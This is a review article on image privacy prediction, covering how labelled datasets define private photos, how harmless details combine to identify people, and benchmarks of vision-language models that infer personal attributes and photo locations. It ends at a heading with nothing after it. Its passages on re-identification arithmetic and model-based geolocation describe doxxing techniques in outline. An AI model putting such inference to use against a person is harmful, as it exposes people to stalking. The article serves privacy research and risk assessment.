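# Privacy in images: from detecting sensitive objects to judging combinations and context

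## How do computers decide that a photo is private?

Image privacy prediction is a branch of computer vision in which software estimates whether a photo is safe to share. It is mainly used to warn people when a photo they are about to upload to a social network is marked as private, so they can reconsider. Related programs search for private photos that are already online, or cover up a bank card before a photo is shared. Nearly all of these programs learn from examples. People label thousands of photos by hand, and a program adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches most of those labels. It can then score new photos. What counts as private therefore depends a great deal on what researchers ask the labellers.

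*PicAlert!* (Zerr, Siersdorfer and Hare, 2012) described an early system of this kind. The system checked a photo for faces and for small visual patterns typical of furniture, body parts or sports equipment, used the title and tags if there were any, and returned a percentage with a traffic-light colour beside it. The training photos were labelled only private or public, so the percentage estimated how likely a photo was to be private, not how private it was.

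### Two yes-or-no questions

Researchers call this kind of output a binary privacy label, but they use the word "binary" for two different questions. The first is whether the whole image is private. *Learning Privacy from Visual Entities* (Xompero and Cavallaro, 2025) writes this as a function f(I) = y, where I is the image and y is 0 for public and 1 for private. The value of y doesn't show what made the image private. The second question is whether the image contains a particular item from a list, such as a passport, a face or a signature. Each of these is a privacy-sensitive object, meaning a distinct thing in an image that can identify someone or disclose something personal, and each is marked separately as present or absent.

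Baranouskaya and Cavallaro (2025), in *The Impact of Abstract and Object Tags on Image Privacy Classification*, distinguish two kinds of privacy label by how they are assigned. They call a label "subjective" if it comes from judging the whole image, and "object-guided" if it follows from the presence of a listed item. Two careful people should agree about whether a beach photo shows a passport, even though they may disagree about whether the photo is private.

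A simple rule labels the whole image private if any flag is on. With flags a₁ to aₙ, each 0 or 1, the label is y = max(a₁, …, aₙ). But once one flag is on, no other flag can change y, so a passport on a bare table gets the same label as a passport next to a home address and a child's face.

Graded ratings have the same problem if only the highest one counts. In DIPA2, a set of 1,304 images, four annotators rated each listed object separately on whether it threatened privacy and how severe the threat was. Baranouskaya and Cavallaro needed one label per image, so they took each annotator's highest rating on each scale, averaged these across the four annotators, and labelled the image public only if neither average passed the midpoint of its scale. Milder objects therefore do not affect the label, however many there are.

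### What the software puts out

An object detector lists the objects it finds in a photo, giving each a name from a fixed vocabulary, a box around its location, and a confidence score. Several of the privacy classifiers that Xompero and Cavallaro examine count the objects in each of the 80 everyday categories of COCO, a widely used image collection, producing counts such as two persons, one dining table, and three cups. COCO has no category for medicine, so a detector trained on it will miss a packet of pills or give it the wrong name. If detecting medicine is important, someone has to train a special detector for it.

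A scene classifier captures scene context, the visible setting of an image, by scoring the image as a whole rather than the separate objects in it. Models trained on a collection called Places365 give a score to each of 365 kinds of place, such as an airport or a dressing room. Zhao, Mangat and colleagues (2022), in *PrivacyAlert*, included scene context because people may have different privacy preferences for pictures of homes and of public places.

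A second program takes the list of objects from the detector, or the scores from the scene classifier, and labels the photo private or public. Xompero and Cavallaro write this as y = f(d(I)), where I is the photo, d is the detector or scene classifier, f is the second program and y is the label.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a written question and answers in text. If the question is what is on a table, the answer may include the brand of a medicine, a guess at what it treats, and any text legible on the wall behind. The answer isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary, but it can be wrong even when it is fluent. Researchers can also train a VLM to choose between two labels. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned VilBERT, an early VLM, to classify images and their tags as private or public.

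### What the labellers had to decide

Four collections of labelled photos come up again and again in this field, and the people who labelled them had rather different jobs.

For PicAlert, Zerr and colleagues gathered 90,000 photos uploaded to Flickr, a photo-sharing site, over four months in 2010. They made the labelling a game with five photos per step, in which 81 players aged 10 to 59 labelled 37,535 images. Players had to imagine that they had taken the photos themselves. They were to label a whole photo private if it had to do with "the private sphere (like self portraits, family, friends, your home)" or contained objects "that you would not share with the entire world", such as a private email. All other photos were public, though players could also choose "undecidable".

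An image got its final label if at least 75% of its judges agreed, which gave 4,701 private and 27,405 public images. *Uncertainty-aware Personal Assistant for Making Personalized Privacy Decisions* (2022) reports that 17% of PicAlert images have conflicting labels, and uses a stricter rule that makes an image private if even one annotator considered it private. A photo that three judges called public and one called private is therefore public under the 75% rule but private under the stricter one.

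Zhao and colleagues built PrivacyAlert because they considered PicAlert out of date. They searched Flickr for public-domain images using keywords from ten categories, including nudity, medical conditions and untidy homes, and paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 20,000 of the images. Three workers labelled each image in one half of the set, and five labelled each image in the other half. The workers had to imagine that they had taken the photos, knew the people in them, and were about to post them on their favourite social network.

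The workers then chose among four answers. "Clearly private" meant that nobody should upload the image at all, and "private" kept it to the worker and a few trusted people. "Public" meant that anyone in the worker's own social network could see it, and "clearly public" meant anyone online. The dataset merges these answers into two classes and goes by the majority, so its labels no longer record which of these audiences the workers chose. A worker who would show a photo only to her own network counts as a vote for "public", even though Zhao and colleagues define public images in the dataset's online record as "safe to be shared with everyone". The network-only answer accounted for 30.3% of the annotated images.

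In the original release of PrivacyAlert, 1,704 of the 6,800 images, about a quarter, are labelled private. Xompero and Cavallaro list 6,793 images, and Baranouskaya and Cavallaro (2023), in *Human-interpretable and deep features for image privacy classification*, could obtain only 6,288 because images disappear from Flickr. Zhao and colleagues chose the proportion of private images, so it is weak evidence of how often people post private photos. Public images outnumbered private ones nine to one before the researchers discarded enough public images to reach three to one, and every image had already been posted online for anyone to see.

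The workers did not agree especially well. Their Fleiss' kappa on the two-class labels was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two photos of the same welcome-home ceremony, uploaded together under the same tags, received opposite labels.

The VISPR dataset, introduced in *Towards a Visual Privacy Advisor* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2017), labels the kinds of personal information that an image discloses. Its annotators were not asked about sharing. The researchers drew 104 candidate attributes from European and American privacy rules, the rules of social networks, and their own look through posted photos, and ended with 68. Of these, 67 are kinds of personal information and the last is "safe", used when nothing else on the list applied. Annotators worked from definitions and examples and ticked every attribute they could see. Three annotators divided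 the images among themselves, so a single person made the first decision on each image, though the team went back over the rarer and more sensitive attributes. The dataset contains 22,167 images, nearly all from Flickr, with an average of 5.2 attributes each.

VISPR's 67 attributes include passports and credit cards, but also hair colour, hobbies and sports. Under the any-flag rule, almost any image with a person in it is therefore private, and Xompero and Cavallaro cite earlier researchers who observed that every VISPR image of people is labelled that way. Orekondy and colleagues did not intend this use. They argued that people differ too much for a binary label to work, and combined the attributes with each user's stated preferences. Other researchers converted the flags into private and public labels, and one group that merged VISPR with PicAlert kept only 32 of the attributes for this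 purpose.

*VizWiz-Priv* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2019) records where private content appears in an image, as well as whether there is any. The dataset began with 13,626 photos taken by blind users of an app that sends a picture and a question to a remote helper. An annotator outlined each private region and assigned it one of 23 categories, or marked the image "safe for public consumption as is". Two experts then checked all the annotations. In a trial on 250 images, they agreed 90% of the time on whether an image contained anything private. The final dataset has 8,862 private regions in 5,537 images, and the team replaced those regions with generated content before releasing it.

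Many of these photographers photographed the private thing on purpose. Someone who photographs a pill bottle to find out which pills are in it isn't helped by software that hides the bottle or asks for another photo without it.

The PicAlert and PrivacyAlert labels measure comfort with sharing, or how willing people say they would be to share someone else's image if it were their own. The flags in VISPR and VizWiz-Priv mostly record what is visible. None of the four measures inference risk, the chance that an observer can work out an identity or a personal fact from the image. Comfort with sharing can easily be a poor guide to inference risk. A person may be mortified by a photo of her messy kitchen, even though a stranger would learn little from it, and relaxed about one with her street sign in the background.

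### A woman in a café

Suppose a photo shows a woman in a café, facing the camera. A medicine packet is on the table, and the café's name is on the wall behind her.

At least three VISPR attributes apply. Her face counts as a "complete face". The packet falls under "medical history", which Orekondy and colleagues define as "Photographs of medicine or medical prescriptions". The name on the wall falls under "visited landmark", which includes any text with the name of a business. The image is private under the any-flag rule, and the face alone would have been enough.

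The attribute behind the medicine flag is called medical history, but its definition only requires a picture of medicine. The flag is therefore the same whether the packet belongs to the woman, to the friend holding the camera or to whoever had the table before, and whether it contains hay fever tablets or HIV drugs. Nothing in the list connects the packet to the face or to the name on the wall.

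The café's name is on the wall for every customer to read, but it could still affect privacy when combined with other details. A quasi-identifier is a detail, such as a postcode or birth date, that does not identify a person alone but can do so with others. For photos, Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026), in *Contrastive Privacy*, point to posture, body shape and clothing. Someone with background knowledge may recognise a person from these even after redaction, the hiding or replacing of part of an image. The café's name could likewise help someone who knows the regulars identify a person in the photo.

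Other facts about the photo are not in the image. Suppose the woman sends it to her sister to ask whether these are the right tablets, and a week later the café posts the same file on its public page as an advertisement. A scene classifier will return the same scores both times because the scene context is the same, but the social context, which covers who shares the image, about whom, with whom, and on what terms, has changed.

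Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is the standard account of why that matters. It holds that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of its social context, such as health care, education or family life. Nissenbaum, in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five parameters:

- the subject, the person whom the information is about
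- the sender, who passes it on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the information type, such as health or whereabouts
- the transmission principle, the condition under which it flows, such as consent, confidentiality or a court order

Changing one of them can be enough to turn a proper flow into a violation. Bit by Bit's *6.6.3 Privacy*, a passage for researchers who use personal data, gives the example of a doctor sharing a patient's records. Few people would be bothered if the doctor passed the records to another doctor, but many would be if the doctor sold them to a marketing company, even though the records are equally sensitive in both cases.

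When the woman writes to her sister, she is both subject and sender, and they both understand that the picture goes no further. In the advertisement, the café is the sender, the public is the recipient, and nobody has asked her. A program given only the image can make a fair guess at the information types and perhaps the subject, but the sender, recipient and transmission principle must come from other sources. There may also be several flows to judge at once, as Bissias and colleagues warn, because a picture can include other people and objects that are inappropriate to share even when its main content is appropriate.

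Privacy settings crudely supply some of the missing information, mainly who will see the photo. In *Privacy Intelligence*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give the example of Alice, who posts photos of a holiday with her partner Bob and makes them visible only to people who know her. David knows Alice, so he sees them. Bob may not have wanted David to learn that he and Alice are a couple, but Alice's setting doesn't account for Bob's wishes.

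## How can harmless details in a photo add up to a disclosure?

David can work out that Alice and Bob are a couple from seeing them away together in Alice's holiday photos, even though nothing in the photos makes this explicit. This is a mild case of compositional risk, where details taken together create more risk than each would alone.

Details can combine in at least three ways. Several ordinary cues, such as a uniform and a street, may together fit so few people that an observer can identify the person. An object such as a medicine packet may disclose a fact about somebody, and a face beside it suggests who that is. The setting can also change what an object means, so a form that could be about anything on an office desk suggests a patient when it is on a clinic desk.

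### Narrowing down who someone is

Suppose a photo from a city of 1,000,000 people shows somebody in hospital scrubs and a staff lanyard, at home in a recognisable district. Say that 1 in 50 residents wears scrubs to work, 1 in 20 lives in that district, and 1 in 200 has that hospital's lanyard. If the cues are independent, so that having one makes a person no more or less likely to have the others, the expected number of residents who fit all three is:

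1,000,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 × 1/200 = 5

Even the lanyard, the rarest of these cues, fits 5,000 people on its own.

These cues aren't independent, though. If everyone with the lanyard wears scrubs, the scrubs add nothing once the observer has seen the lanyard, and 5,000 × 1/20 = 250 people are left. If the hospital is in the same district and 1 in 5 of its staff live nearby, 1,000 are left. The correct calculation is:

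number left = N × P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Here N is the population, A, B and C are the cues, and P(B | A) is the share of people with cue A who also have cue B.

Correlation sometimes makes a combination rarer than multiplying the fractions would suggest. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes a Chicago postcode that consisted mainly of a retirement community, where fewer than 12 residents were under 65. Being under 65 is common, but in that postcode it nearly identifies someone. Sweeney concluded that one generally can't predict how rare a combination is from how rare its parts are. Averaged over a whole population, however, correlated cues carry less information than independent ones, so multiplying the fractions usually overstates what an observer knows.

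People often do the same arithmetic in bits. A cue that matches 1 in k people gives log₂ k bits, and the bits from independent cues add up. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts postcode, sex and birth date at 29.7 bits combined. The US population is between 2²⁸ and 2²⁹, so this is plausibly enough to single out everyone, although Cook notes that he assumed independence several times.

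Sweeney instead used census counts to estimate that 87% of the US population in 1990, or 216 million of 248 million people, had a probably unique combination of five-digit postcode, sex and full date of birth. The share fell to 53% with town in place of postcode, and to 18% with county. Golle (2006) repeated the exercise in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He couldn't explain the gap because he lacked the details of Sweeney's method, but he suspected that part of it came from the 1990 data, which gave ages by postcode only in broad bands.

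A photo rarely shows a full date of birth, and this matters a lot. With only the year of birth, Golle found that postcode and sex single out just 0.2% of Americans, and that the typical person under 50 is hidden in a group of about 200. A stranger guessing an age from a face will usually do worse than the right year. (A birthday cake with a number on it, posted on the day, is another matter.)

Naming a person whom the details single out also takes other data that links those details to a name. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars and showed that its names and addresses could be matched with hospital records released without names. In a later study of volunteers who had shared their DNA data, about 579 people gave their postcode, sex and birth date, and she named 241 of them, or 42%, according to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*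 (2013). Nearly all the names were correct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* stresses that the method works when other data, such as a voter list, is available. Similarly, an observer who has narrowed the hospital photo to five people needs a staff list, or must already know some of the staff, to name them.

### Tying a fact to a person

The woman in the café has a medicine packet in front of her. The packet alone suggests that somebody has a certain condition, while her face shows what she looks like. An observer who sees both may conclude that she has the condition, and this link is the sensitive part.

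*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of risk on this link. It gives a photo a large risk λ if a model can connect the private details in it to a particular target person, and a much smaller risk ε if it can't. This definition is an assumption about what matters rather than a measured result, but it fits the café photo well. A colleague of the woman already knows her face, so he doesn't need to narrow down a city of a million people, and the photo only has to show him the packet.

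The formula doesn't account for wrong links. If the tablets belong to the friend holding the camera, the colleague has learned nothing true about the woman, but his false belief may still harm her.

### Reading an object from its setting

When the text on a form is too small to read, the form's location can still suggest what it is. On a bank counter it might be a loan application, and on a clinic desk it might be a medical history. But the clinic setting alone doesn't show whether the person behind the form is a patient, a nurse or a patient's relative.

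Bayes' rule shows how the two cues combine. Suppose half the people photographed in the clinic are patients, and patients are three times as likely as everyone else there to have a form in front of them. Seeing the form then raises the odds that someone is a patient from 1:1 to 3:1, or from 50% to 75%. In an ordinary office, where hardly anyone is a patient, the same form barely changes the estimate.

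*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example with a photo of a dormitory room. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, recognised the logo of the Green Bay Packers, a Wisconsin football team, on the wall and inferred that the occupant probably came from Wisconsin. On a shelf in a sports shop, the same logo would reveal much less about anyone. But the researchers didn't test the same object in different rooms, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the setting contributed to the inference.

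### What models infer about people outside the photo

The dormitory photo was part of a larger test of whether VLMs can work out personal facts from pictures that mostly show no people. Tömekçe and colleagues collected images from Reddit, where most people post under pseudonyms. They labelled each image themselves with what they could work out about the poster, using only the picture and web searches. The labels covered sex, age, income, education, occupation, marital status, place of residence and where the photo was taken. They then read each poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted. This left 554 labels, about 90% of them from images with no part of a person in view.

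GPT-4V agreed with 77.6% of the labels overall and with 76.4% of those from images without people. It did best on sex, at 94.5%, and worst on income, at 46.3%. Its accuracy for place of residence was 87.0% when a correct country counted even if the label named a city or state, and 58.4% on a stricter count. For the place where the photo was taken, the stricter count lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 34.8%.

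These success rates don't apply to photos picked at random, because the researchers chose forums likely to contain revealing pictures. They kept a label only where one of them had already managed to infer it, so photos that give nothing away never counted against the model. Some labels may also be wrong, because the researchers kept them even when the poster's comments didn't mention the subject.

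The labelling took about 40 hours of human work, worth $1,400, while GPT-4V processed the whole set in five minutes for $12. Anyone willing to spend an evening studying a stranger's kitchen photo could always have learned something from it, but most people were safe because nobody would bother. A fast, cheap model weakens that protection even if it is no better than a person.

*PriMobiBench* (2026) used phone screenshots to test whether VLMs could build a profile of the phone's owner. The VLMs reliably put explicit personal details in the right place in the profile. They were much less successful at inferring attributes, and their results on this varied more from model to model.

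### Putting scattered pieces together

MultiPriv tests whether models can combine details from several images into a profile of one person. Sun and colleagues avoided exposing anyone real by inventing 40 people, each with ten images and a written description. Faces, names and fingerprints link each person's images and description to each other and to facts such as an address or state of health.

The benchmark covers 36 kinds of private attribute and has nine tasks, in English and Chinese. Four test perception, such as reading private text in an image or locating a face. The other five test reasoning, such as deciding whether two images concern the same person, or following a chain from a face to a place to an identity. The researchers tested more than 50 models, and most of the leading ones date from 2025.

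They conclude that reasoning drives the risk more than perception does. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored 0.466 on perception and 0.825 on reasoning. But the two scores measure different things, so the gap between them supports this conclusion less than it appears to. The reasoning score is mostly plain accuracy. The perception score includes exact matches of extracted text and how well a box drawn by the model overlaps the right part of the image, so a model can lose marks for a sloppy box even if it reads the document perfectly.

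Two of the five commercial models also scored lower on reasoning than on perception. One was GPT-5, which scored only 0.46 on reasoning, largely because it refused many questions and refusals counted as failures. It was right on 91% of the questions it answered.

The same paper has better evidence from tests that changed only how much a model reasoned. When Sun and colleagues prompted for explicit reasoning, Llama 4 rose from 0.85 to 0.91 and Qwen3-VL from 0.86 to 0.93. Versions of Qwen3-VL trained to reason at length also beat the ordinary versions at all three model sizes, by 0.03 to 0.04. So reasoning does help a model link details to a person, but these models already scored above 0.8 without the extra reasoning. The evidence therefore supports the claim that reasoning adds to the risk more clearly than the claim that it accounts for most of the risk.

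The smallest reasoning version of Qwen3-VL scored 0.871, almost the same as a version eight times its size. People can run a model that small on their own computers, where a commercial provider's refusals don't apply.

The records of the 40 invented people were made to be linked, whereas real photos have missing evidence, irrelevant details and strangers in the background. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites studies in which combining several images produced increasingly detailed profiles. *PAL-Bench* (2026) is closer to how photos accumulate in practice. Its task is to use evidence spread across many dated pictures to reconstruct facts about album owners and the names and relationships of 653 people around them.

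### Where a photo was taken

Location is easier to score than most inferences because researchers can measure the distance between a guess and the true location. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California. Their collection, DoxBench, includes photos of homes, staged selfies, and reflections in glass and car bodies. They tested 13 models and 268 people recruited online who had little experience of locating photos. A guess counted as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the right spot, the radius that California law uses to define precise geolocation.

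With one guess per photo, Gemini 2.5 Pro precisely located 19.7% of the photos and GPT-5 located 17.4%, compared with 6.0% for the human participants. With three guesses, GPT-5 reached 22.0%. The models are clearly better than an untrained person, but they still miss most of the time. Half of GPT-5's usable single guesses were off by more than 4 km, and it gave no usable answer for about a fifth of the photos.

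Even a precise guess covers a circle of about one square kilometre, which can contain thousands of homes. The models also did worse on photos taken at homes than on portraits in public places, and worst on the reflections.

In February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International published *Nowhere to Hide?*, a more alarming assessment, with researchers from three universities. It warns that VLMs can locate "any given photo" with "striking speed and accuracy", and lists covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) among the immediate risks.

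Measured accuracy varies widely with the type of photo. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, some of them from the same three universities, tested 25 models on four sets of images. GPT-4.1 came within 1 km on 61% of a set chosen to resemble social media posts. About 85% of those images contain text, which must help. It came within 1 km on 19.1% of 3,000 Flickr photos, and within 100 km on only 11.6% of street views from around the world. "Any given photo" is therefore too strong for the models they tested, though the risk is real for the kind of photo people post.

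A model might also do well because it saw the same photo during training. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* (Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, early 2026) ruled this out by using 100 private photos that had never been online, nearly all from Europe. Gemini 3 Pro named the right country for 93% of them and the right city or a more precise place for 66%. Because the 66% includes city-level answers, it can't be compared with the share of guesses within 1 km in other studies.

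In the newest results, from October 2026, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (*Not Where You Think*, 2026) assembled 525 ordinary outdoor photos from six world regions and removed those with famous landmarks or other direct signs of location. Gemini 3 Flash located 25.7% of the photos to within 1 km and 58.5% to within 25 km. GPT-5-mini located 17.0% to within 1 km using a procedure the researchers designed for the task, but only 7.6% when they just asked it for the location. Both are smaller, cheaper models, so these figures probably understate what the best current ones can do.

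Shi and colleagues also looked at which cues appeared in Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning. Plants and climate each came up for 75% of the photos it placed only roughly, and signs came up for 69% of those it placed within 1 km. A model's stated reasons aren't always what produced its answer, but this pattern fits the argument that broad landscape features narrow the location to a region and a small detail then narrows it to a spot within that region. In one example, the model placed a photo in a shopping district in Austin, Texas, partly because three chain shops were visible. Each chain has branches in many cities, but far fewer places have all three together.

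### Wrong answers and real harm

Combining weak cues can also produce a wrong location. Di Gisi and colleagues describe a photo of a harbour in Sicily that Gemini 2.5 Pro placed in Lebanon. Its reasons included palm trees, a flat-roofed building with arches, warm evening light and a dry Mediterranean look. These cues are strongly correlated because they are all common around the Mediterranean. After the first one or two, the others add very little, and none favours Lebanon over Sicily.

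An early mistake in a model's reasoning about a photo can lead to others. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports a 2025 test in which xAI's Grok mistook a flood in Spain for one in Venice. Models in the test often reasoned from an earlier wrong conclusion, and those that got the place wrong often got the date and the photographer wrong too.

In the hospital example, if an observer reads each of the three cues correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, she gets all three right only 73% of the time. In the other 27%, at least one cue is wrong, and the five people she is left with may not include the right person.

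Gemini 3 Flash had a similar problem in the October 2026 test. Its median error was 9 km, but its mean error was 521 km because a minority of guesses were very far off. Someone who gets a single guess can't tell from these averages whether it is accurate.

Luo et al. and Shi et al. both assumed an attacker who has the image and no other information about the person in it. Their results overstate the risk in one way, because a correct location doesn't tell the attacker the person's name. They understate it in another, because real stalkers often know their victim already, or have an account name and years of earlier posts, and may need a photo only for the last missing detail.

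People have been harmed this way. Both teams cite a Japanese singer whose stalker worked out where she lived from a reflection in her eyes in a selfie. That was in 2019, before any of these models existed, so a determined person could do it without them. Older software can also do better than the models. When the investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 geolocation tests in June 2025, Google Lens, an image search tool, beat most of the language models, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*.

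None of these benchmarks measures how often people use VLMs to find or expose someone, or how much more often this happens because VLMs are available. Shi and colleagues cite a US government estimate that 2.7 million people were stalked with the help of technology in 2019, but that figure isn't an estimate of stalking through photos. The benchmarks do show that an attempt now takes little skill and, in the October 2026 test, cost less than 20 cents per photo. Guesses that are right a quarter of the time are a poor basis for tracking a whole population, because somebody has to check every answer, but they are much more useful to a person with one target and time to check.

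## Do people judge the objects in a photo one by one or together?

An observer can learn more from a photo by combining its details. But people deciding whether to post a photo may not combine them. They might notice the most embarrassing thing in the picture and ignore the rest, in which case software could match their judgements fairly well by finding that one thing.

Akcay, Rao and colleagues, in *More than Meets the Eye* (February 2026), tested this with pictures that differed by one or two objects. They concluded that privacy software "must move beyond binary recognition" and take combinations and context into account. Their ratings show that yes-or-no flags lose a lot of information, but they are much weaker evidence that people weigh objects in combination.

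### How the experiment worked

It is hard to isolate the effect of one object in real photos because they differ in lighting, background and many other ways. So the researchers generated their pictures with OpenAI's Sora and used its editing function to add objects while leaving the rest of the scene much the same. Half the pictures were set in a café and half in an office. One closely resembles the photo of the woman in the café, with medicine on the table and "Elm Street Café" on the wall. The researchers call the name on the wall a "landmark".

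Each picture had one of three main objects: a face, a piece of paper such as a form or receipt, or a computer or phone screen. Each main object had five possible background objects, which appeared one at a time and in every possible pair. Including the picture with no background object, this made 16 pictures per main object and 48 per setting.

Participants rated how comfortable they would be sharing each picture, from 1 ("not comfortable at all") to 5 ("very comfortable"). For the pictures of faces, they had to imagine that they were the person shown and were posting to their own social media account. The paper often reports these ratings reversed, as a "perceived privacy level" that goes up as comfort goes down.

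Each participant rated 30 of the 48 pictures, because the researchers worried that people would get tired and rush if they rated them all. Participants first rated each main object alone and with each of its five background objects, then ranked those five by sensitivity. The survey then showed the background object they had ranked least sensitive together with each of the other four, which made ten ratings per main object.

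The researchers sent the survey to 73 people they knew and asked them to pass it on. Of the 109 people who finished it, the researchers excluded 17 whose ratings contradicted their own rankings. The remaining 92 people, 51 for the café and 41 for the office, were highly educated. Of these, 85 had a university degree, including 24 with a doctorate.

### Adding one object

Mean comfort with sharing a face alone was 3.13, slightly above neutral, but it fell to 1.65 when medicine was also in the picture. The table gives the change in mean comfort for every background object, with "n.s." marking changes that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

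| Main object | Added object | Change in café | Change in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Medicine | −1.78 | −1.10 |
| Face | Another person's face | −0.37 (n.s.) | −0.71 |
| Face | Poster | −0.55 | −0.22 (n.s.) |
| Face | Tattoo | −0.22 (n.s.) | −0.05 (n.s.) |
| Face | Landmark | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.20 (n.s.) |
| Paper | Address | −1.22 | −0.76 |
| Paper | Signature | −1.16 | −0.85 |
| Paper | Birth date | −0.57 | −0.73 |
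| Paper | Photo of a face | −0.33 (n.s.) | −0.59 |
| Paper | Full name | −0.25 (n.s.) | −0.32 (n.s.) |
| Screen | Phone number | −1.59 | −1.05 |
| Screen | Username | −1.57 | −1.17 |
| Screen | Email address | −1.37 | −1.00 |
| Screen | Reflected face | −0.47 | −0.80 |
| Screen | Date | +0.25 (n.s.) | +0.02 (n.s.) |

Akcay and colleagues ran these 30 separate tests and report no correction for multiple comparisons. The large drops, such as those for medicine and usernames, would remain significant after any reasonable correction, but the effect of the poster in the café (p = 0.03) would not.

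The results count against a binary privacy label, since the any-flag rule gives the same label to the picture that scored 3.13 and the one that scored 1.65. But software could fix this by giving each object on its list a weight, with medicine's much larger than a tattoo's, and it wouldn't have to consider combinations.

The experiment had no picture of medicine without a face, so we can't tell from the medicine result whether people connect the medicine to the face. They might be just as reluctant to post a photo of pills on an empty table.

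Tattoos, landmarks and full names made little difference to the comfort ratings. Akcay and colleagues suggest that people underestimate what such details reveal, but ratings of comfort alone can't establish this.

### Café or office

People who saw the office pictures were less comfortable than people who saw the café pictures. The gap was 0.81 points for a face alone and 1.14 points when another person was in the picture. Eight of the 18 comparisons between the two settings were significant, and all eight showed less comfort in the office.

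With medicine in the picture, however, the gap was only 0.12, and it was about as small for addresses, signatures, email addresses, usernames and phone numbers. The setting mattered mainly when the picture contained nothing very sensitive. The scale may partly explain this. The published averages imply that comfort with the medicine picture was about 1.7 in the café and 1.6 in the office, so both groups were close to the minimum of 1.

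Another person's face lowered comfort significantly in the office but not in the café, and the researchers take this as a sign that background objects matter more in professional settings. The rest of the table doesn't really support this, since medicine, addresses, signatures and all three kinds of account or contact detail lowered comfort more in the café, probably because ratings there started higher and could fall further.

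The café and office pictures also differ in more than their setting. The café pictures show a woman and the office pictures show a man. The researchers assigned the sexes at random, but with only one picture of each kind, this doesn't remove the difference. The text prompt for the office picture also asked for an ID badge on a lanyard, a notepad with scribbled notes, and two monitors showing a spreadsheet and a messaging app. So the "face alone" picture in the office also contained several things that might make someone hesitate, including the kind of screen that the experiment treats elsewhere as a sensitive object. Some of the 0.81 gap may come from these objects rather than from the office setting.

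### Adding two objects

The four extra pictures per main object show what happens when two background objects appear together. Let C(A) be a person's comfort when background object A is in the picture, C(B) the same for B, and C(A, B) their comfort when both are. There are two patterns of interest:

- **Dominance effect:** C(A, B) is about the same as the lower of C(A) and C(B), so the more sensitive object settles the matter and the other changes little.
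- **Co-presence effect:** C(A, B) is lower than both C(A) and C(B), so the two objects together bother the person more than either does alone.

Medicine dominated in 64 (65%) of the 98 joint ratings that included it. Usernames dominated in 59% of theirs, phone numbers in 53%, addresses and signatures each in about a third, and dates in 6%.

The co-presence effect was less common. Among pairs that more than a handful of people rated, it was most frequent for a poster and a tattoo, where 15 of 40 people (37.5%) were less comfortable with both than with either one alone. For a landmark and a tattoo, it was 14 of 50. Akcay and colleagues describe the effect as occurring with related objects, but a poster and a tattoo have no obvious relation. An email address and a username are related, and three of the five people who rated that pair showed the effect, but five people are too few to support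 a conclusion.

The 92 participants gave 1,104 joint ratings. The paper's counts add up to 564 cases of dominance and 176 of co-presence. If no rating is counted twice, about half of the ratings show dominance, about a sixth show co-presence, and the rest show neither.

### Why the numbers favour dominance

Akcay et al. did not test the co-presence hypothesis for statistical significance, because different participants rated different pairs and some pairs had very few raters. For example, only three people rated an email address together with a phone number. The percentages describe this sample and may not hold for other people.

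A more serious problem is that every pair included the object that the participant had ranked least sensitive. Someone who is alarmed by medicine but doesn't care about tattoos will naturally rate a picture of both about the same as a picture of medicine alone. We learn little from this about how she would react to two things that both worry her, such as medicine and another person's face, because she never saw that pair.

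The researchers considered it redundant to show a participant's most sensitive object with other highly sensitive ones, because they thought the picture was already as sensitive as it could be. But that is true only if adding a second highly sensitive object makes no difference, which the experiment was meant to test.

The five-point scale has a similar effect. The mean rating for the picture with medicine was 1.65, so at least 35% of participants must have given it a 1, the lowest possible rating. By the same arithmetic, at least 57% gave a 1 to the screen with a username and at least 61% to the paper with an address. These participants could not have gone lower, even if a second object made them feel worse about the picture. The poster and the tattoo were both mild, so their ratings had room to drop, which may be why the co-presence effect appeared there.

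Other features of the survey could have exaggerated the co-presence effect. The joint pictures came last, and the instructions asked participants to suppose they had "realized" that the photo contained other objects too, which may have made those objects seem like a problem. People also don't always give the same answer twice, so some ratings would drop by chance. The paper counts the people whose comfort fell below both earlier ratings but not those whose comfort rose above both, so readers can't estimate how many drops were due to chance.

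The balance between the two effects is therefore uncertain. A fairer test would pair objects that a participant minds to a similar degree, also show each object alone, and use a scale with more room at the bottom.

The researchers list several limits. Most participants were white and highly educated. People may react differently to generated pictures than to real ones, and the small set of objects may not represent what appears in everyday photos. No picture had more than two background objects, whereas a real kitchen or desk has dozens.

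Akcay and colleagues recommend that software prioritise flagging dominant objects, since these alone often drive people's judgements of pairs. This recommendation is in tension with their call for "compositional object definitions", but the ratings support it better. A program given how much each object bothered a person, and warning only about the worst one, would have matched roughly half of the joint ratings. Akcay and colleagues still argue for combining object detection with context, and have since built an access-control system to follow up the idea.

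### What participants said about their choices

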